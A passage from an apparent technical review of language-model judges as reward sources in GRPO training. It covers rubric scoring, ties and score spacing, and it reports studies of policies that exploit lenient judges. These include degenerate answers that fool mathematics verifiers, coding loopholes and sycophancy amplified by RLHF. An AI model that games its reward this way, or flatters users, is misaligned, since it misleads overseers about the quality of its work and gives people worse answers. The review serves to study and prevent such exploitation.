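With true/false verdicts, a response that names two of three required symptoms gets the same score as one that names none. Zhang and colleagues also tried ratings from 0 to 10 for each criterion, which allow partial credit. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight training settings and produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons.

Again, the result depended on the judge. With gpt-oss-20b, ratings did better than true/false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, and their average advantage over all eight was 1.1 points. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, ratings did better in only three of eight. Three of the 16 differences exceeded twice the larger standard deviation, two favouring ratings and one favouring true/false verdicts.

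The ratings from gpt-oss-20b trained better policies even though they were less accurate than its true/false verdicts in all four settings. The two accuracy figures are not quite comparable, because a rating that is one point off counts as 90% correct, while a true/false verdict is either right or wrong. Ratings were also more repeatable, on a measure that gives similar partial credit, so a change from 7 to 8 counts as a small disagreement. This is reasonable because the reward changes only slightly, but even a small change can reverse the order of two closely matched responses.

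Scoring eight responses on ten criteria each takes 80 calls if the judge checks every criterion separately, but eight if it checks all of a response's criteria together. Batching the criteria in this way lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and gave the better policy in six of 16 comparisons. The smaller judge became more lenient, especially towards criteria near the beginning and middle of the list. On science questions with the 1.7-billion-parameter policy, this judge's tie rate rose from 26.3% to 63.6%, and the share of uniform groups from 2.6% to 33.8%.

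### Why closely spaced scores slow learning

A tie is the extreme case of a more general problem. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues also explain why their perfectly accurate reward model with closely spaced scores taught a policy so slowly. In the simplest case they analyse, the policy has a separate adjustable parameter for each response. Leaving out the KL penalty, a training step changes the parameter for response y in proportion to

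π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

If all the likely responses score close to the average, these changes are all close to zero. In language models generally, the gradient also stays small for some time, because the quantities that determine how fast it can grow are small too. This implies a lower limit on training time.

Suppose a policy writes four responses, A, B, C and D, each 25% of the time, and their true ranking from best to worst is in that order. One reward model gives them scores that are close together, and the other gives them scores that are further apart.

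| Response | Squeezed score | Change | Spread score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | +0.004 | 0.90 | +0.106 |
| B | 0.51 | +0.001 | 0.30 | −0.044 |
| C | 0.50 | −0.001 | 0.60 | +0.031 |
| D | 0.49 | −0.004 | 0.10 | −0.094 |

The squeezed model ranks all six pairs correctly. The spread model ranks B and C the wrong way round, so its accuracy is 83%, but it reinforces A about 28 times as strongly as the squeezed model does. Training with the spread model would improve the policy much faster at first, but would also teach the policy to prefer C to B.

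The same thing happened in experiments with real models. The ground-truth reward had a variance of 0.256, lower than that of any of the five ordinary reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of those imperfect models raised the ground-truth reward faster than training on the ground-truth reward itself.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so response A gets an advantage of 1.16 from the squeezed model and 1.21 from the spread one. The squeezed model is therefore no longer at a disadvantage, as long as its scores are exact. But if each score varied by about 0.02 between calls, the squeezed model's ranking would be mostly random, while the spread model's would hardly change.

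Razin and colleagues warn against raising the variance by multiplying all rewards by a constant. This also amplifies the noise, and in preliminary experiments it did not change the trends they had found. They suggest instead sampling more responses per prompt or training reward models to leave wider margins between responses.

A judge can produce few ties and still be a poor source of reward. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the 3-billion-parameter judge produced the fewest ties in all four training settings when it wrote the critique first, yet it usually trained weaker policies that way. Random mistakes could explain this. If a judge wrongly rejects a criterion for one of two equally good responses, it breaks the tie without adding information.

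Frequent ties need not ruin training, because a group with identical rewards wastes computation but doesn't push the policy in a wrong direction. In one medical setting, gpt-oss-20b as a judge gave all eight responses the same reward in 38.8% of groups when it wrote only verdicts, compared with 6.2% when it wrote a critique first. The policies trained in these two ways still scored almost the same on both medical tests (26.2 against 26.1, and 32.3 against 32.1).

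### Keeping the criteria the same

All these experiments used rubrics written in advance. If a judge writes its own criteria after reading each response, it may assess one response in a GRPO group mainly for accuracy and another mainly for tone, so their scores are not comparable. In *CE-RM*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to write criteria from the prompt alone and then apply the same list to every response. The judge writes its analysis before giving a score from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. The researchers had also tried steps of 0.1, but those scores often did not match the evidence in the analysis.

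Much of the variation in scores came from writing new criteria for each assessment. Before training, the underlying Qwen model's scores for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points when the criteria were fixed and 1.2 when the model rewrote them each time. Training reduced these figures to about 0.4 and 0.7, and raised average accuracy on three sets of test pairs from 72.8% to 81.1%. Averaging four assessments raised accuracy further, partly because averaged scores tie less often.

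These gains carried over to policy training, at least on Arena-Hard. The researchers used GRPO to train a Qwen3-8B policy for 250 steps, with four responses per prompt. On creative-writing prompts, the policy scored 37.6% when trained with a judge that wrote separate criteria for each response, 42.9% with fixed criteria, and 48.0% with fixed criteria and four averaged assessments. The confidence intervals are about ±2 to 3 points.

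Hu and colleagues' judge therefore improved policies even though it wrote its analysis before its score. Unlike the off-the-shelf judges in Zhang and colleagues' study, it had learned to assess responses this way. Nobody tested a version that scores first. The 250-step run, like the Qwen team's 90-step runs, may be too short to show whether the policy would learn to mislead Arena-Hard's judge.

### Rubric rewards in longer training

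Longer runs show that a rubric does not stop a policy from exploiting its judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Three stronger models from different companies checked the judges' verdicts. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted and measured the importance-weighted share that all three stronger models rejected.

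With GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it did not rise, staying between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so the exact turning point may differ in another run.

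Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. The judges accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. Each judge checked all the criteria in one call, which may have made the weaker one more lenient, as batching did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

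Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a stronger judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write responses, and calculate how probable those responses would be if the policy had seen only the question. As the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted, this probability moves closer to the responses' probability with the rubric shown. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger models' reward peaked. GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising almost to the end, so it did not indicate when to stop training.

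A better judge does not correct a bad rubric, however. The three stronger models compared answers to medical questions from the starting policy and from the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b. They chose the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but chose the starting policy's answer on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness.

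The models may have marked the new answers down for their length, but length alone would not explain lower factual correctness. The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list what an answer should say than every way it could go wrong. Zhang and colleagues also graded their policies with rubrics, so the judge settings that did best in their tests may not produce the best answers overall.

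Researchers have begun to address both problems. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of criteria at every training step, so the rubric keeps changing as the policy trains. It also tracks how many criteria the training judge accepts but a stronger judge from another model family rejects. Removing criteria at random leaves the average balance between rewards and penalties unchanged, so it can't add a missing penalty for false claims. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before policy training.

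## Predicting which judge error a policy will amplify

Mahmoud and colleagues' warning sign appears only during training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict before training which of a judge's errors a policy would amplify. Their judges are language models that compare answers to mathematics problems with a reference answer. The setup is close to RLHF because the judge's verdict is the only reward, but each problem has one correct answer that a program can check, whereas a preference judge has no reference answer.

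The errors they studied are false acceptances, in which the judge marks a wrong answer as correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such judges, finds that they tend to err towards acceptance, though some err towards rejection. Many judges even accept degenerate answers, which make no attempt at the problem. Lyu and colleagues sorted these answers into 14 patterns.

### Exposure

Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates:

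exposure = rate at which the starting policy produces the pattern × rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it

The expected number of times a pattern is rewarded in each training step is the number of responses per step, multiplied by how often the policy produces the pattern and how often the judge accepts it. With 256 responses a step, a pattern that the policy produces 3% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about 256 × 0.03 × 0.60 = 4.6 times. One that the policy produces 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 95% of the time is rewarded only about 1.2 times. The first pattern is rewarded almost four times as often, even though a test of the judge alone would rank the second as the greater danger.

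Both rates can be measured before training. Lyu and colleagues used 471 problems to test each judge on every pattern, and sampled 4,000 responses from each starting policy on each of two prompt sets, one hard and one easy.

### How the experiment worked

The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never wrote degenerate answers by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any of the patterns. Even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 of them per step.

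The researchers therefore seeded the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them with answers showing each pattern. Across three versions of the policy, each pattern was seeded once at each rate. This varied how often the policy produced a pattern without changing how often a given judge accepted it.

They then trained policies with GRPO for 300 steps against seven judges, in 36 main runs. Four judges had six runs each, three on hard prompts and three on easy ones. The other three, held out to test whether the method transferred, had three runs each on hard prompts. The last three runs used policies without seeded patterns. For each pattern, they measured the share of test responses that showed it, were wrong and fooled the judge. The pattern counted as amplified if this share rose by at least 5 percentage points in two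 consecutive tests.

### Exposure and accuracy as predictors

Policies amplified at least one pattern in 12 runs. The table shows how often each measure gave its highest score to the pattern a policy amplified first. For the four judges in the main comparison, it also shows the AUROC, which is the chance that an amplified pattern scores higher than one that was not amplified (0.5 for random guessing).

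| Measure | Top-ranked pattern amplified first | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| Judge's false-acceptance rate | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Policy's production rate | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first pattern the policy amplified had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest production rate, but it had the highest product of the two. The acceptance rate still has a high AUROC because it correctly rules out the many patterns that a judge hardly ever accepts. It is less useful for choosing among the remaining patterns.

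Judge accuracy predicted amplification worse than chance, scoring 0.379, which fits the earlier finding that agreement on fixed data predicts training results poorly. Each judge has only one accuracy figure, so accuracy cannot rank patterns within a run, and the score reflects differences between only four judges. The most accurate judge, at 98.5%, was also the only one whose policies never amplified a pattern, so high accuracy is not harmful in itself. The researchers measured accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers, which contain almost no degenerate ones, so it is a poor measure of this kind of error.

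Two related judges show this more directly. One is a small reasoning model, and the other is a version that Huang, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned to check answers (*From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025). Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate, but in their experiments a policy learned to exploit only the fine-tuned judge. Lyu and colleagues saw much the same. The fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate and the original 93.3%, yet on hard prompts policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. Both judges faced the same starting policies, so the difference came from what they accepted. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original.

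The judge that no policy exploited, xVerify, has only 0.5 billion parameters and gives its verdict without any reasoning. It accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems. Huang and colleagues also found that a verdict-only judge resisted exploitation, and suggest that an answer can steer a judge's written reasoning towards acceptance. But xVerify's training may matter as much as its output format. Comparing an answer with a reference is also simpler than the open-ended scoring in which Meta and Yale's non-reasoning judges failed.

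### Predictions made before training

Exposure also predicted roughly when amplification would begin. The researchers fitted a line to the 12 runs:

log(step) = 5.64 − 1.03 · log(rewards per step at the start)

Doubling the exposure therefore roughly halves the time to takeoff. The line puts takeoff at step 58 for a pattern that starts at 4.6 rewards a step, and at step 230 for one that starts at 1.2. But no pattern that started below 1.92 rewards a step took off in the main runs, often because another pattern took off first. When Lyu and colleagues applied this threshold to the three held-out judges, it correctly predicted whether amplification would occur in eight of nine runs.

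A line fitted after the fact is weaker evidence than a forecast, so they recorded predictions for ten further runs. In six, they seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. They chose each pair so that exposure favoured one pattern while either the acceptance rate or the production rate favoured the other. The table shows two of the six runs.

| Judge | Pattern | Produced | Accepted | Rewards per step | Amplified first |
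|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | A | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes |
| | B | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | C | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| | D | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure appeared first, always in the first half of the predicted range of steps.

In the other four runs, a rule blocked one pattern, as a developer might do after discovering it. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would amplify first in three of these runs, while the acceptance rate did not predict it in any. Blocking the pattern with the highest acceptance rate did not change which pattern the policy amplified first. Blocking the pattern that had previously been amplified first delayed amplification by only 10 and 20 steps before the policy amplified a different one.

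### Why it happened only on hard prompts

No policy amplified a pattern on easy prompts, which were problems the original policy had solved in five to seven of eight attempts. This held even when a pattern started with as many as 9.4 rewards a step. In seven of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in their prompts, the policy amplified the pattern on the hard prompts, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts.

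The judges were no more lenient on hard problems, accepting 14.7% of degenerate answers on both kinds. What differed was the value of each acceptance. In a GRPO group of eight, if the judge accepts a share q of the responses, each accepted response gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

When the judge accepts only one response in a group of eight, that response has an advantage of 2.47, compared with 0.54 for each accepted response when it accepts six. Training therefore reinforces a degenerate answer more strongly on a hard prompt, where it may be the only response in its group to earn a reward, than on an easy prompt, where several correct answers also earn one.

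A rejected response is penalised more when more of its group is accepted. Its advantage is −1.62 in the group with six acceptances, compared with −0.35 in the group with one. Suppose the judge accepts a pattern 60% of the time. With one acceptance per group, the pattern's average advantage is 0.6 × 2.47 − 0.4 × 0.35 = 1.34. With six, it is 0.6 × 0.54 − 0.4 × 1.62 = −0.32, so training discourages the pattern even though the judge usually accepts it. Training reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the average response in its group.

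Lyu and colleagues also tested a score that takes this into account:

production rate × (pattern's acceptance rate − average acceptance rate) / standard deviation of the rewards

Its AUROC was 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure, mostly because it gave low scores to patterns on easy prompts. It also helps explain the one failed prediction with a blocked pattern. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time but accepted 26% of the policy's responses overall, so the pattern had almost no advantage.

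Dividing by the standard deviation widens the gap in advantage between hard and easy prompts but does not create it. Without the division, an accepted response would have an advantage of 0.875 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, a ratio of 3.5 instead of 4.6. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the division gives extra weight to prompts the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. On a large set of mathematics problems, they calculate that it raises these prompts' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%. Removing the division would therefore weaken the reinforcement of degenerate answers on hard prompts, but a lone accepted answer would still receive a large advantage.

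The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of two datasets. The gap in advantages remained when comparing problems within one dataset, but the researchers did not train policies on hard and easy problems from a single source.

### How far the prediction reaches

All the evidence comes from one small policy, trained for 300 steps on problems with whole-number answers. The 12 runs with amplification started from three seeded policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Each of the six two-pattern runs had its own starting policy, which makes them stronger evidence. A larger policy might also find a pattern outside the 14 listed, and exposure cannot be calculated for an error nobody has identified.

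Seeding the policy with degenerate answers is a more serious limitation. In the main runs, these answers replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than ordinary data would contain. The experiment shows what happens once a policy produces them a few per cent of the time, but not how a policy would start producing them without seeding.

Exposure also predicts only the first amplified error. In the run with patterns A and B, the policy began to amplify B ten steps after A, and B had replaced A by the end. Once A fills most of a group, the group's average acceptance rate approaches A's own 69%, so A stops gaining while B, at 86%, keeps gaining. In all six runs where the policy later amplified another pattern, the judge accepted that pattern more often than the first. A developer planning a long run should therefore also watch patterns with high acceptance rates that the policy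 still produces occasionally.

Forecasting when exploitation will begin is harder if the training settings change. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes. A policy that exploited a loophole more often at the start did not always come to rely on it sooner. The timing depended on prompt order, the number of responses per prompt and the learning rate, and it varied between repeated runs with the same settings. The fitted line for timing should therefore not be used with a different training recipe. These findings don't contradict the exposure results, which mainly compare patterns competing within the same run.

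Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to forecast runs of a 4-billion-parameter model. On average, its forecasts were off by 11.3% for the typical step at which half the responses exploited the loophole.

### What a check for preference judges would need

A preference judge does not accept or reject answers, so its counterpart to a false acceptance rate would be a reward gap. This is the extra score a response gets for a feature such as flattery, beyond what any real difference in quality deserves. The best available model for such a check is *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), which examines agreement with a user's mistaken belief. If p is the share of the starting policy's responses that agree, and the gap is their average reward minus that of responses that correct the user, then under a strong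 KL penalty

change in p ≈ p · (1 − p) · gap / β

With p at 0.3, a gap of 0.02 and β at 0.1, agreement rises by about 4 percentage points. This increase is closely related to exposure. The product p · (1 − p) · gap equals p times the difference between the average reward for agreeing and the average reward overall. Lyu and colleagues divide this quantity by the standard deviation to get their refined score.

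Shapira and colleagues measured the gap by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt and scoring them with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As predicted, best-of-n selection increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. But they tested only one behaviour and did not predict which of several behaviours a policy would amplify first. Under stronger optimisation, a few responses with extreme rewards can also outweigh the average gap.

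Their prompts contained known factual errors, so they could tell which responses deserved the higher score. Most preference data doesn't establish this with certainty, and the judge's own scores can't establish it either. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the scores are insufficient for judges that accept or reject answers. Afrin and Shihab proved a similar result for errors that a whole ensemble shares. Checking a judge therefore requires independent labels for at least some responses, and for preference judges these would usually come from people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared preference models with people on several known biases and found that the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

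A developer would also need a list of features to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated possible explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 response pairs and reduced them to six suspected biases. The researchers then rewrote rejected responses to add one bias at a time while trying to hold quality constant. They used the results to retrain reward models, but the same edits could measure a reward gap. Production rates might be easier to obtain than in the mathematics experiment, because ordinary policies flatter users and write overlong answers without seeding.

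Prompt difficulty would also need a different measure. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so a flattering response that scores 5.1 when the other seven score 5.0 gets the same advantage as the only accepted answer in a group of eight. The riskiest prompts for a preference judge may therefore be those where the other responses score almost the same, whether or not the prompts are difficult. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing this division improved policies trained with a Bradley–Terry reward model, and attributes the improvement to less amplification of noise.

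Correcting the most exposed bias would probably not end the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that removing one bias from a preference reward shifts training pressure onto others that tend to occur with it. Similarly, when a rule blocked one pattern, Lyu and colleagues' policies moved to another. After each correction, a developer would have to remeasure the remaining biases on responses from the current policy.
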